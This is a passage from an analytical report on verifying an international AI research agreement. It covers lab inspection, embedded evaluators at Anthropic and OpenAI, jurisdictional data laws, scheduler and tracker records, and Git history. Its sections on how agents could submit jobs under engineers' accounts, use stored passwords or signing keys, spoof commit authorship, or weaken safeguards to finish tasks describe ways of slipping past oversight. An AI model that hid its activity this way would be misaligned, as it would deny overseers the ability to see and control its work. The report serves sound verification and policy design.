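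The article's example for AI is much less intrusive than whole-lab inspection. Under its hypothetical agreement, each side declares its largest training runs in advance and lets the other monitor them. Even this monitoring could show a rival how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which facilities do national security work. The inspected state would also have to consider what better analysis tools might extract from the same data years later. Resident inspectors who read a lab's messages and code would learn all of this and more, unless some technical filter limited what they could see.

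### Whether theft makes the secrets worthless

The commentary replies that states can already steal what inspectors would see. Researchers move between labs, publish papers and post breakthroughs on the company Slack. A government can bribe or coerce an employee, hack the network or hide spyware in hardware before delivery. Keeping a determined state out would be enormously difficult even for a lab that closed the obvious gaps. If a country raced ahead, its methods would soon reach its rival anyway, so inspectors would give away little more.

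That answer is fair for a single clever algorithm, which one careless employee can reveal in a conversation, but it is less convincing for everything else a lab knows. Thieves take what they can reach and may not know whether it is complete or current. But a resident inspector could read every repository on the day the code changed and ask the engineer what it does.

Anthropic evidently believes it still has secrets worth keeping. It redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, defended the decision in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and might give others a roadmap for going faster. A company has reasons to be overcautious, but the redactions would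 be pointless if its rivals already had the information. They also covered the evidence on how AI speeds up research, which inspectors of automated research would most need to see.

The reply also covers only trade secrets, while Coe and Vaynman worry about vulnerabilities too. The commentary itself suggests that if one country withdrew access, the other could poison the first country's training data or attack its chips with malware. Inspectors who had spent a year studying the lab's systems would know where to target such attacks.

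A working agreement would make copied methods less valuable, because neither side could use them for forbidden research. They would regain their value if the agreement collapsed, and the country that had been ahead would have lost more. The War on the Rocks article similarly argues that a leader expecting a lasting advantage has little reason to accept monitoring at all.

The theft argument therefore reduces the drawbacks of whole-lab inspection, but they remain substantial. Governments might still accept them if they feared each other's automated research more than the loss of their own methods. The alternative is to wait for technology that reveals less. Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, told the podcaster Liron Shapira that the United States does not yet have the technology to confirm that China had stopped. Human inspectors could start sooner, but they would see far more than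 they needed.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

American labs began admitting outsiders in 2026 under voluntary arrangements. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same and give them "employee-like access". That month's White House accord encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC report carried by Formosa Deportiva.

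Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. This arrangement is separate from the study of research speed. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what they cover. The team does not have access to model architecture, so a treaty inspector on the same terms could not fully examine an experiment in which an agent redesigned a model.

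OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations, which it named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms vary:

| Assessor at OpenAI | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers; six people for four months | OpenAI may withhold information for security, technical or intellectual property reasons, and approves which staff they speak to |
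| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | Covers one run at first, and less than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour; six weeks from early December | OpenAI decides on requests for more access; no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

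These terms fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but sees the terms as a retreat from the September pledge.

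Apollo's terms also let it publish something an employee said in an interview only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. A treaty inspector could not work under these terms, because the lab under suspicion would decide which testimony counted.

Some evaluators also have business ties to the labs. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture for its evaluation work, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR and Transluce take no payment from the labs for their assessments, though they accept free computing.

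All of these evaluators study the safety of models and company practices, and a lab can end the arrangement or decline to renew it. Their reports may still be useful to treaty negotiators. Transluce has promised to publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI approved or refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

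## The boundary of the inspected site across clouds and countries

A lab can employ its researchers in one city, train models on rented chips in another country, keep its code with an outside hosting company and send its logs to a storage service that copies them to several data centres. An inspector with access to every room in the lab's headquarters may therefore not reach the computers that hold its records. An agreement that promises access to "the lab" must define what the lab includes.

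Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention use a perimeter, which suits a factory because the reactors, the tanks and most of the paperwork are inside the fence. A perimeter around an AI lab's offices would enclose little except desks and laptops, and one around a data centre would include the machines of many unrelated customers.

### A site defined by control

The Convention defines a plant site as the "local integration" of plants "under one operational control", together with their offices, research laboratories and storage areas. An AI agreement could keep the test of control but drop the requirement that everything be in one place. The inspected site would then include every system under the lab's control that can run, store or record AI research, whatever country it is in.

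Nuclear safeguards already extend beyond a state's borders. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has safeguards agreements that cover peaceful nuclear activities on a state's territory, under its jurisdiction or "carried out under its control anywhere", as Nikitin notes in *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. A further protocol, approved by the agency's board in 1997, extends to research that uses no nuclear material. A state must declare such research, wherever it takes place, if the state funds, authorises or controls it, or if someone else does it on the state's behalf. Under the IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004), states should list each organisation and location in a separate entry, including those abroad. In one hypothetical example, a state called Ruritania declares a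 study at a nuclear centre in another country because Ruritanian specialists take part in it.

The protocol has weaker reporting requirements for private research. A state need only make "every reasonable effort" to report it, and only if it concerns enrichment, reprocessing or certain kinds of nuclear waste. Most frontier labs are private companies, so an AI agreement that copied this distinction would apply its weakest reporting requirement to the organisations that matter most.

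"Control" also needs a definition. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires cloud and communications providers to disclose customer records in their "possession, custody, or control", inside or outside the United States (CustomsMobile 2018). This test replaces location as the deciding factor (Swire 2020, *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control*). But the Act does not define the phrase, and if a treaty left a similar gap, a lab could give the keys to its log storage to a trustee company abroad, then claim that it no longer controls the logs. *Legal Access to the Global Cloud* warns that companies outside the United States can already shelter data from the exclusive reach of US law by changing how their cloud service manages it.

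A definition based on where a company is registered would leave another gap. Under the data rules in the Department of Justice's *Title 28*, a US company's foreign branch counts as American, but its foreign subsidiary does not, however much of it the parent owns. A lab could escape a treaty with that definition by setting up a local company to hold each cluster. A safer definition would treat a system as under a lab's control if the lab owns it, pays for it, can administer it, or can tell someone else to run work or fetch records on it.

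### What the inventory must contain

The lab would declare everything it controls in an inventory of accounts, clusters, storage, repositories, log stores, subsidiaries and contractors. Take an invented lab with its headquarters in Shanghai. Its Finnish subsidiary rents a cluster from a local data centre company, and its Malaysian subsidiary owns a second cluster. An American company hosts its code. China, Finland and the United States have joined the agreement, but Malaysia has not. The entry for the Finnish cluster might look like this:

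| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Permanent reference number | 0117 |
| Type of system | Cluster with log storage |
| Owner and operator | The Finnish data centre company |
| The lab's link to it | The Finnish subsidiary pays for it and administers it |
| Location, including backups | Two street addresses in Finland, with coordinates |
| Capacity | 8,000 AI chips |
| Administrators | 14 named people, 11 of them in Shanghai |
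| Records it holds | Scheduler records and agent transcripts |
| Linked entries | 0032 (code that runs on it), 0101 (accounts that can submit jobs) |
| Opening and closing dates | Opened 3 March 2026, still in use |
| Areas for managed access | One folder of customer data |

Inspectors can use the owner's name to find out whom to ask for a second copy of the records, and the list of administrators to see who could delete the first copy. In this case, those administrators are mostly people in Shanghai. An entry for a contractor would also include the work the contractor does for the lab and which of the lab's systems it can enter.

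The IAEA asks for many of the same details, such as a project number, the state's link to the work, any foreign collaborators and the places where managed access may apply. But it expects updates only once a year, by 15 May. An engineer can open a cloud account in minutes, so a lab should record each change within a day or so. It should also keep closed accounts on the list, since they may still hold old records.

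Small systems belong in the inventory too. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, assume, pessimistically, that developers will be able to spread the training of a large model over several data centres with little loss of efficiency. They conclude that inspections would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones. The sample rule goes further because it has no size threshold. If an agent can start an experiment on a single rented server, the lab should declare the server.

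### Testing the inventory for omissions

Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while under a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The discovery of that programme, and later events in North Korea, persuaded the IAEA that inspectors must look for undeclared activities as well as check declared ones. An AI inspectorate should likewise assume that an inventory may be incomplete.

Inspectors could start by giving each large cloud provider the lab's company names, tax numbers, email domains, payment cards and administrators, and asking it to search its customer records for every matching account. The provider would return only the matches, which would protect its other customers. The lab would then have to explain any account missing from its inventory. Inspectors could also check the inventory against the lab's cloud bills.

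Job scripts and configuration files on the lab's own systems also contain the addresses of the clusters and storage they use. Inspectors could compare these addresses with the inventory, search the systems at those addresses for more, and repeat until they find no new ones. The lab's sign-in system may list the outside services that employees use for work.

Two separate searches can give a rough idea of how much both have missed. Suppose the providers find 40 of the invented lab's accounts and the search through its code finds 30, with 24 accounts on both lists. The providers have found 24 of the 30 accounts from the code search, or 80%. If they found the same share of all the lab's accounts, the total is

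N = (40 × 30) / 24 = 50.

The two lists together contain 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different accounts, so about four of the estimated 50 are on neither. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by catching, marking and releasing animals and then counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The method assumes that the searches are independent and that every account is equally easy to find. A deliberately hidden account is likely to escape both searches, so the true number missing is probably higher.

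### What a Host State would have to do

Inspectors cannot demand records from a Finnish company unless Finland has agreed to let them. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers such cases with the concept of a Host State, a country whose territory contains another state's facilities, such as a foreign army's depot. The OPCW notifies both states of an inspection at the same time. The inspected state keeps its usual duties, while the host must admit the inspectors, help them reach the site and support their work. Both states can object to particular inspectors in advance.

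These rules fit a depot better than a rented cluster. Where a site belongs to a private company, the Convention normally treats the country it stands in as the inspected state. For the invented lab, that would mean three inspections, with three governments each negotiating how much to reveal, and none in Malaysia, which has not joined. An AI agreement should instead name the lab's home state as the inspected state for the whole inventory and treat the other countries as hosts. Each host would have to:

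- admit inspectors to data centres on its territory
- order local companies to search their customer records and hand over the lab's
- issue a preservation order, which is an instruction to stop all deletion and alteration of specified records from a stated moment
- exempt these disclosures from its data laws

The exemption matters because the Convention obliges inspectors, subject to their diplomatic immunities, to respect the host's laws. Hosts should also accept all four duties when they join. If a host could decide at each inspection whether to accept them, a lab could put its most sensitive records in the country most likely to refuse.

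In the invented case, Malaysia has accepted none of these duties. Under the Convention, an inspected state with a facility in a non-member country must take "all necessary measures" to get inspectors in and, if it fails, must show that it took them. China could satisfy that rule by producing copies of its written requests to the Malaysian government. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that an agreement could define a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. That would be harsh on China if the refusal really came from Malaysia. A simpler rule would forbid labs to keep research systems in any country that has not accepted a host's duties.

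### Data laws in the United States, the European Union and China

Even a willing host country may have laws that forbid a company to hand over the records. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), the United States adopted new limits on cross-border data transfers in 2025, joining dozens of jurisdictions that already had them, including EU countries and China.

The American code host is subject to the Stored Communications Act, which generally bars providers from disclosing the contents of a customer's files without the customer's consent or a legal order. US courts can issue warrants for those contents if there is probable cause to believe they contain evidence of a crime, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act*. The CLOUD Act extends such warrants to data stored abroad. But breaking an AI agreement is not a crime unless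 Congress makes it one, so inspectors would need the lab's consent or a new American law.

The 2025 US limits on data transfers would matter more if Chinese inspectors visited an American lab. The Department of Justice's *Data Security Program* (2025) describes their aim as stopping foreign adversaries from using commercial activities to obtain Americans' sensitive data in bulk. The limits do not cover training code, because they exclude trade secrets and other data that do not relate to an individual. They could cover agent transcripts full of users' medical questions, though a treaty inspection may not count as a commercial transaction. The rules also exempt transfers that an international agreement requires, according to the University of Washington's *Exempt Data Transactions*.

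Two European laws protect the Finnish records. The General Data Protection Regulation covers personal data, such as the names in a job record. Under Article 48, a foreign authority's order to disclose such data has force only if it is based on an international agreement with the Union or a member state, although the regulation allows transfers on some other grounds. The Data Act, most of which has applied since September 2025, deals with other data. Its Article 32 requires cloud providers to prevent foreign governments and international bodies from obtaining data held in the Union where that would conflict with European or national law.

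These rules can conflict with American ones. An American demand for data from a European provider with a US subsidiary can extend to data held by the European parent if the subsidiary controls them, according to Global Data Review (2019). If the Finnish data centre company had an American subsidiary, it could receive an American order to disclose the lab's records that had no force under European law.

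Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids organisations and individuals to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies without official approval. The Personal Information Protection Law has a similar rule for personal data. It is unclear whether a treaty inspectorate would count as a law enforcement body. Officials could also classify a lab's research plans as state secrets, or designate its records as "important data", which a company cannot send abroad until the government has assessed the security risks.

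But these laws leave room for treaties. Article 36 requires Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests under the treaties China has joined, and the American and European rules also allow for international agreements. An AI agreement should therefore explicitly authorise the disclosures and name the inspectorate as a permitted recipient. A treaty between the United States and China alone would not authorise disclosure of the Finnish records, because Article 48 requires an agreement with the Union or one of its members.

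### The invented lab, record by record

The table applies these rules to the lab's main records.

| Record | Who holds it | Whose consent inspectors need | Law that could block disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research plans and approval records | The lab, in Shanghai | China, as the inspected state | Data Security Law; state secrets law |
| Scheduler records and agent transcripts from the Finnish cluster | The Finnish data centre company, on behalf of the lab's subsidiary | Finland, as Host State, and the lab, as customer | General Data Protection Regulation for personal data; Data Act for the rest |
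| Scheduler records from the Malaysian cluster | The lab's Malaysian subsidiary | Malaysia, which owes the inspectors nothing | Malaysian law, with no treaty duty to override it |
| Code and its history of commits | The American code host | The United States, as Host State, and the lab, as customer | Stored Communications Act |

The agreement can require China to order the lab to give its own consent. The lab's administrators in Shanghai can log in to all four systems, so inspectors could read most of the records there without travelling elsewhere. But they would see only what the lab's accounts displayed. To check that nobody had edited the records, they would want copies directly from the Finnish company and the American code host. The Malaysian cluster's records would be the weakest evidence of the four, because the lab owns the cluster, no outside company holds its records, and inspectors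 cannot enter the building.

### Where the boundary fails

Personal devices are hard to include in the inspected site. An engineer could ask an agent on her home computer to design an experiment, then type the settings into the lab's experiment tracker herself. That would break the sample rule if nobody had approved the experiment, but the only agent transcript would be at her home. The control test could in principle cover the computer because she used it for the lab's work. But the lab cannot list a machine it does not know about, and inspectors would usually need her permission or a warrant to search it. A lab could forbid work on personal devices and let only company computers open its code, but she could still describe the problem to an agent from memory.

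Undeclared accounts are easier to find if someone opened them in the lab's name. A search of customer records would miss an account that an employee paid for with a private card or bought through a reseller. Baker and colleagues distinguish accounting for the use of known data centres from finding hidden computing power. Their methods are for projects that use thousands of chips for months, but Barnett estimates that many innovations need only a few chips, which one private account could supply.

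A lab could also move its work to a partner outside the agreement. The American data rules ban arrangements meant to evade them, and one example in *Title 28* describes a subsidiary that hires a foreign shell company, knowing the shell will pass the work to the subsidiary's parent. An AI agreement could adopt a similar ban and, like the nuclear protocol, cover work that others do on the lab's behalf. Neither rule would cover an independent company in a non-member country that ran the forbidden experiments for its own reasons and published the results. The lab could then use a method its own agents would have needed approval to test. Inspectors could ask where the method came from, but they would have no right to enter the company that developed it.

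## Experiment trackers and job queues

Once inspectors know which clusters a lab controls, they can find out what ran on them. Most of that information is in the job scheduler and the experiment tracker, but neither was designed to show whether a person or an AI agent came up with an experiment.

### One experiment from submission to result

In the invented case from the first section, an agent submits a job at 02:14 on a Tuesday to test a new way of ordering training data. Suppose the lab uses MLflow, an open-source experiment tracker, and Slurm, the scheduler that runs most research clusters, according to *RASER* (2026). The manual for Slurm's *sacct* command, which displays job records, lists more than 100 fields, but inspectors would need only about a dozen.

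When the agent submits the job, Slurm gives it a number and stores the login name (`User`), the account it runs under (`Account`), the time (`Submit`), the full command (`SubmitLine`) and the working folder (`WorkDir`). Once enough chips are free, Slurm starts the job and adds the start time (`Start`), the machines (`NodeList`), and the chips and memory allocated (`AllocTRES`).

The training script then opens a run in the tracker. MLflow automatically adds the user's name (`mlflow.user`), the script's name (`mlflow.source.name`) and the commit identifier (`mlflow.source.git.commit`). The script sends the tracker its settings, such as the learning rate, and its results as training proceeds. When the job ends, Slurm records the time and a state such as "completed", "failed", "cancelled" or "out of memory", and MLflow records its own final status.

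The table lists the main fields, including those of a popular commercial tracker described in Weights & Biases' *View a specific run in a project*. A frontier lab may use its own software with different field names, but it would need much the same information.

| Fact | Slurm | MLflow | Weights & Biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitter | `User`, `UID`, `Account` | `mlflow.user` | Author |
| Time | `Submit`, `Start`, `End`, `Elapsed` | `start_time`, `end_time` | Start time, Runtime |
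| Hardware | `AllocTRES`, `NodeList` | No automatic tag | Host name, System hardware |
| Code version | None; `SubmitLine` and `WorkDir` give only the command and folder | `mlflow.source.git.commit` | Git state |
| Settings | The job script, if the lab saves it | Logged parameters | Config |
| Parent run | Shared number in `JobID`, for jobs submitted as a batch | `mlflow.parentRunId` | `group`, a label the user types |
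| Outcome | `State`, `ExitCode` | `status`, logged metrics | State, Summary |
| Purpose | `JobName`, `Comment`, `WCKey` | Experiment name, `mlflow.note.content` | Project name, Tags, Notes |

Many companies instead run their jobs on Kubernetes, a system for managing software across large numbers of machines. A Kubernetes job record includes a creation time and the service account whose permissions the job uses, but has no field for the person who submitted it. The server's audit log can include that name, but only if the lab has turned the log on. Inspectors at such a lab would have to ask for the audit log as well as the list of jobs.

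### What the fields prove

These records are good evidence that a job ran, when it ran and what hardware it used. The scheduler writes those entries automatically, and a lab that falsified them would also have to make them match its computing totals.

By default, Slurm shows an ordinary user only that user's own jobs, on one cluster, since midnight. To see more, an inspector would need an administrator's view and a query that covers all clusters and sets an explicit start date.

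A restart can also hide a violation. When a job goes back into the queue, Slurm resets its submission time and by default displays only the latest record. Suppose the machine running the 02:14 job fails, and Slurm puts the job back in the queue at 10:00. The engineer approved the run at 09:30, so the default listing would make it look as if the approval came before the submission. The inspector has to ask for duplicate records to see the original submission time.

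Experiment trackers don't always record the version of the code that ran. MLflow stores the commit when someone runs a script, but not when they run the same code in a notebook, an interactive document that many researchers use for quick tests. Weights & Biases stores the latest commit, which may not be the code that ran. For this reason, *Reproducing W&B Runs*, the Kempner Institute's guide for researchers at Harvard, tells users to commit their changes before launching a run. If an agent edited a file and ran it without committing the change, the record would point to the previous version. Slurm can keep a copy of the job script, and Weights & Biases a copy of the code, if the lab has turned those features on.

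The evidence of purpose is mostly labels that someone typed. Slurm's `WCKey` is arbitrary text for grouping jobs, and in Weights & Biases the code that launches a run supplies its group and job type. A run called "data-order-flagship" would be a useful clue for an inspector checking the sample rule, but the same run could be called "test3", and the agent may have chosen the name.

None of the standard fields records approval or whether an agent chose the experiment. MLflow has a field for source type, but its possible values are "notebook", "job", "project", "local" and "unknown".

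### Whose account it is

Agents often work under the account of the person who started them. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (Zheng, Marthen and colleagues, 2026) studied a Harvard research cluster from 7 July to 1 August 2026, when 1,611 users submitted about 7.1 million jobs. Users who ran coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex were 19.5% of observed users but accounted for 55.8% of the jobs and 42.7% of AI chip time.

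The researchers could not get these figures from the job records alone, because agents and people shared accounts. They installed software on the login machines to check the running programs five times a second and trace each one back to the program that had launched it. They counted activity as the agent's if the chain led to a known agent, counted it as the person's if the chain led to a person's terminal with no agent in between, and excluded everything else.

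A lab could do the same, but it would have to start before the inspection, because the chain of programs disappears when the programs close. The method also depends on a list of known agents. A frontier lab's best agent may be unknown outside the lab, so inspectors would need the lab to identify it.

A tracker can also show an engineer's name on a run she did not start, even if nobody has tampered with the record. This can happen with service accounts, which are logins for automated work such as nightly tests and may be shared by several programs. Weights & Biases' *How do I log runs launched by continuous integration or internal tools?* explains that a lab can attribute a service account's runs to a particular person by putting that person's username or email address in a setting.

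NVIDIA's *Service Accounts*, part of the documentation for its Run:ai platform, lists a field for the email address of the person who created each account. Inspectors can question that person, but the account may have existed for two years before an agent used it. Use of a service account also does not prove that an agent was involved, because an ordinary timer can submit jobs through one.

### Four hundred runs in one night

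In an invented set of records, one engineer's account submits 400 runs between 20:00 and 08:00. Each run trains a small model for about 90 seconds on eight chips, with something adjusted after the previous result. Loss measures the model's error, so lower is better.

| Run | Submitted | State | Commit | Change since the previous run | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20:00 | Completed | a41c | | 3.412 |
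| 2 | 20:02 | Completed | a41c | Learning rate raised | 3.398 |
| 3 | 20:04 | Completed | a41c | Learning rate raised again | 3.405 |
| 147 | 00:23 | Out of memory | a41c | Batch size doubled | |
| 148 | 00:25 | Completed | b90e | Code edited to process each batch in two halves | 3.371 |
| 400 | 07:58 | Completed | f27d | New setting added, which sorts the training data by difficulty | 3.302 |

The 400 runs take 1.5 minutes each on 8 chips, or 80 chip-hours in all. Inspectors who started with the jobs that used the most computing power, as AI Frontiers proposes, would probably never examine these runs.

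A new run started every 1.8 minutes for 12 hours, so a program was submitting them rather than the engineer. That program was not necessarily an AI agent, because researchers have long used automatic searches to find good settings. The researcher decides which settings may vary and by how much, and the program tries one combination, then uses a formula to choose the next one based on the result. This is so common that MLflow's documentation uses it as an example of when to group many child runs under one parent.

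An ordinary hyperparameter search also runs overnight under its owner's account and adjusts each run based on the previous one. It does not break the sample rule, because the search program is not an AI agent and only fills in the numbers for an experiment that a person designed.

Runs 1 to 3 fit either explanation. The change between runs 147 and 148 is harder to attribute to a search. An ordinary search program would have recorded the failure and tried other numbers, but someone or something rewrote the code within two minutes. Run 400 uses a setting that did not exist at the start of the night. The engineer could have made both changes if she was awake, but an agent is more likely.

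The absence of such changes would not clear her, though. An agent could design the experiment, write an ordinary search program, launch it once and wait. All 400 runs would then have the same commit and the same parent, as they would if the engineer had written the search herself. Inspectors also cannot rule out an agent just because the jobs came in as an array, which is one submission that Slurm expands into many numbered jobs. *RASER* describes a system that runs AI agents themselves as job arrays.

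Zheng and colleagues measured several habits that could help inspectors decide which records to examine:

| Measure on the Harvard cluster | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to check a job, edit and resubmit | 16.3 minutes | 30.1 minutes |
| Resubmissions within 10 minutes | 37.5% | 24.7% |
| Jobs cancelled | 10.3% | 2.3% |
| Jobs finished within one minute | 32.7% | 9.3% |
| Queries to the scheduler per job | 3.18 | 1.87 |

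These are differences between groups, and they make a poor test for a single job. Suppose inspectors flagged every job that finished within a minute, on a cluster where agents submitted 55.8% of the jobs. The flagged share would be

0.558 × 32.7% + 0.442 × 9.3% = 18.2% + 4.1% = 22.3%.

About 82% of the flagged jobs would be agents' jobs, and the test would miss two-thirds of what the agents did. Some of the difference may also arise because people who adopt agents do different work from those who don't. An automatic search that a person launched from a terminal would count as human activity in this study, so the figures do not measure how well inspectors could tell an agent from a search.

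High job volume is also a weak sign of automated research. The *IN2P3 Computing Center 2024 Workload Dataset* (2026) covers 44.7 million jobs at a French research computing centre. A single user submitted 27.9% of them, an average of about 34,000 a day, which is far more than 400 in a night. Almost all the centre's jobs were small ones that scientists typically submit in bulk, so the user was probably running an ordinary data-processing pipeline.

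The 400 records would therefore justify a closer look but would not be enough to decide the case. An inspector could ask the engineer for the file that set the limits of the search and check whether she wrote it before 20:00. If no such file exists, the agent transcript becomes the main evidence.

### What researchers have learned from job records

Researchers outside the labs have few records like these to practise on. Companies and universities release collections of job records, called traces, but these mainly serve people who study how to run clusters efficiently. *LM-SimBench* (2026) says that two well-known traces, AcmeTrace and Alibaba's, contain scheduler logs, timings, measurements of hardware use and records of failures. User and job names are among the fields an inspector would need most. Alibaba masked both to protect privacy in one trace, which covers 1.26 million jobs over 69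 days, according to *Can We Recycle Our Old Models?* (2025).

*Semantic-Aware Scheduling for GPU Clusters with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a trace of 500 training jobs from a cluster of 1,024 AI chips, including the jobs' code, logs and hardware measurements. An inspectorate could use records like these to train its staff if a lab added the names of the people who submitted and approved each job.

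Other studies try to identify a job without using its label. *Using Malware Detection Techniques for HPC Application Classification* (2024) compares program files with known ones, as antivirus software does. The method's F1 score, which combines the share of identifications that are correct with the share of true cases found, averaged 90% on 5,333 samples from 92 applications. The method could reveal a training program disguised as a weather model, but it would be less useful inside an AI lab. All 500 jobs in the trace from the 1,024-chip cluster used the same codebase, so identifying the program would not show which jobs tested something forbidden.

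Measurements from the chips can show what kind of computation a job performs. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025) sorts jobs by whether the chip's calculating speed or its memory limits them, which helps a cluster's managers more than an inspector. Two studies from 2026 address the more relevant problem of recognising AI training:

- Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings such as power, temperature and memory use from 1,404 runs. Their software told training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work as training. On the hardest unfamiliar cases, its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87%.
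- Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured electrical current with an external probe. From 930 recordings of five seconds each, they separated training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy and an average F1 score of 0.955.

These error rates are low enough to help check a claim that a cluster did no training. But under the sample rule, training is legal if a person designed and started it, or approved the agent's experiment first. An approved run and an unapproved one can use the same code, data and chips, in which case inspectors could not tell them apart by measuring the chips. Scher similarly expects that inspectors could not enforce most realistic definitions of restricted research by classifying what chips do alone.

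### Making the records decisive

Inspectors would learn much more from these systems if the agreement required labs to use them differently. The most important change would be to give each agent its own identity. Zheng and colleagues argue that computing centres should treat agents as "first-class principals", meaning users with their own identity and rules. They propose this to make clusters run efficiently and safely, but it would also help inspectors. Slurm's `User` field would then contain the agent's name, and a separate register would list the model behind it, the person who started it and the dates it was active.

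Weights & Biases already lets customers create service accounts with their own keys, and these do not use up paid seats. To show which agent started each run, the lab would have to give each agent its own account and switch off the setting that puts a person's name on the agent's runs.

Separate identities fail if an agent can use a person's login. Zheng and colleagues warn that agents may weaken safeguards to finish a task, and an agent on an engineer's computer can often use the passwords stored there. A lab could require people to touch a physical security key before submitting a job under their own name. This would annoy researchers who submit dozens of jobs a day, though one touch could cover a whole search. It would also leave a gap in the evidence, because an engineer could still submit an experiment that an agent had designed.

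Purpose labels have a small precedent on VISPA, a shared research cluster where users can add a project label to the command that submits a job, according to *Enabling users to work sustainably on shared institute computing resources* (2026). The labels are optional, and the cluster's managers introduced them to add up each project's energy use. An AI agreement would need to require a label from a fixed list of purposes and have the scheduler reject any job without a label. A lab could still label a forbidden experiment as customer support, but inspectors could compare the label with the code, and the lab would find it harder to call the mismatch an oversight.

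Each job an agent submits should also carry the reference number of the decision that approved it, and the scheduler should not start the job until it has found that decision. In Slurm, the number could go in the general `Comment` field or in `SystemComment`, which a plug-in normally fills and only an administrator can change. The engineer and her agent could not alter a number in `SystemComment`, but the lab's administrators could.

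The 400 runs would be much easier to judge if the records gave the agent's own name as the submitter and pointed to an approval that the engineer had signed at 18:40, for up to 400 runs with different learning rates and batch sizes. Runs 1 to 147 would comply, including the one that ran out of memory. Run 148 changed the code to fix the memory fault, and inspectors and the lab might disagree about whether that made it a new experiment. Run 400 tested a new way of ordering the data, which the engineer had not approved. The sample rule requires approval for each experiment but does not define what counts as a new one, so the agreement would have to define how much an agent may change before it needs another approval.

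## Code repositories

In the invented example, the tracker entry for run 400 names a commit, f27d. Inspectors can open that commit in the lab's code repository, see which lines changed, and trace the change back to its origin or forward into the flagship model's training code. Most software teams manage their repositories with Git, a program that makes some parts of a commit much harder to falsify than others.

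### What Git stores

Git identifies each commit by a hash, a short code that it computes from the commit's contents. Changing a single character of the contents produces a different hash. *Git's Core Data Model* lists the contents as the full set of files, the identifier of the preceding commit (the parent), a message, and a name and time for both the author, who wrote the change, and the committer, who saved it. The author and committer are often the same person. The table shows what commit f27d might contain.

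| Part of the commit | Invented entry | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | f27d (the first four of 40 characters) | Git computes it from everything below |
| Files | Hash of the full set of files | Git computes it from the files |
| Parent | e6b2 | Normally the commit the user was working from |
| Author and date | The engineer, 3 March, 07:56 | The user can type any name, email address and date |
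| Committer and date | The engineer, 3 March, 07:56 | The user can change these too |
| Message | "Sort batches by difficulty" | Free text |
| Signature | None | Optional; requires a private key |

The recorded author of a Git commit is easy to falsify. Git has one command option that overrides the author's name and another that overrides the date, and it can also read the author's and committer's details from settings on the user's computer. As in job records, an engineer's name can appear on an agent's work without any intent to deceive.

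Altering a commit later is harder. Suppose the engineer wants f27d to show a time on the previous evening. Changing the date changes the commit's identifier. The next commit contains the old identifier as a reference to its parent, so she has to remake that commit and every later one, as the programmer Ciro Santilli points out. Software can do this in seconds, but anyone with an older copy would see that the identifiers no longer match.

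If inspectors wrote down the newest identifier on each branch at every visit, they would notice at the next visit if the lab had altered that branch's earlier history. They would not need a copy of the code. Git has traditionally used the SHA-1 hash function, and newer versions can also use the stronger SHA-256, according to the Git mailing list. An agreement should require SHA-256. Even then, the identifiers would not reveal an entry that was false from the start.

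A signature shows that someone with a particular private key endorsed the commit's exact contents, which makes it harder to forge a commit in a colleague's name. However, signing is optional, according to ManKier's copy of the *git-commit* manual. A signature also does not prove that the commit's date is correct, and an agent on an engineer's computer may be able to sign with her key.

### Marks that agents leave

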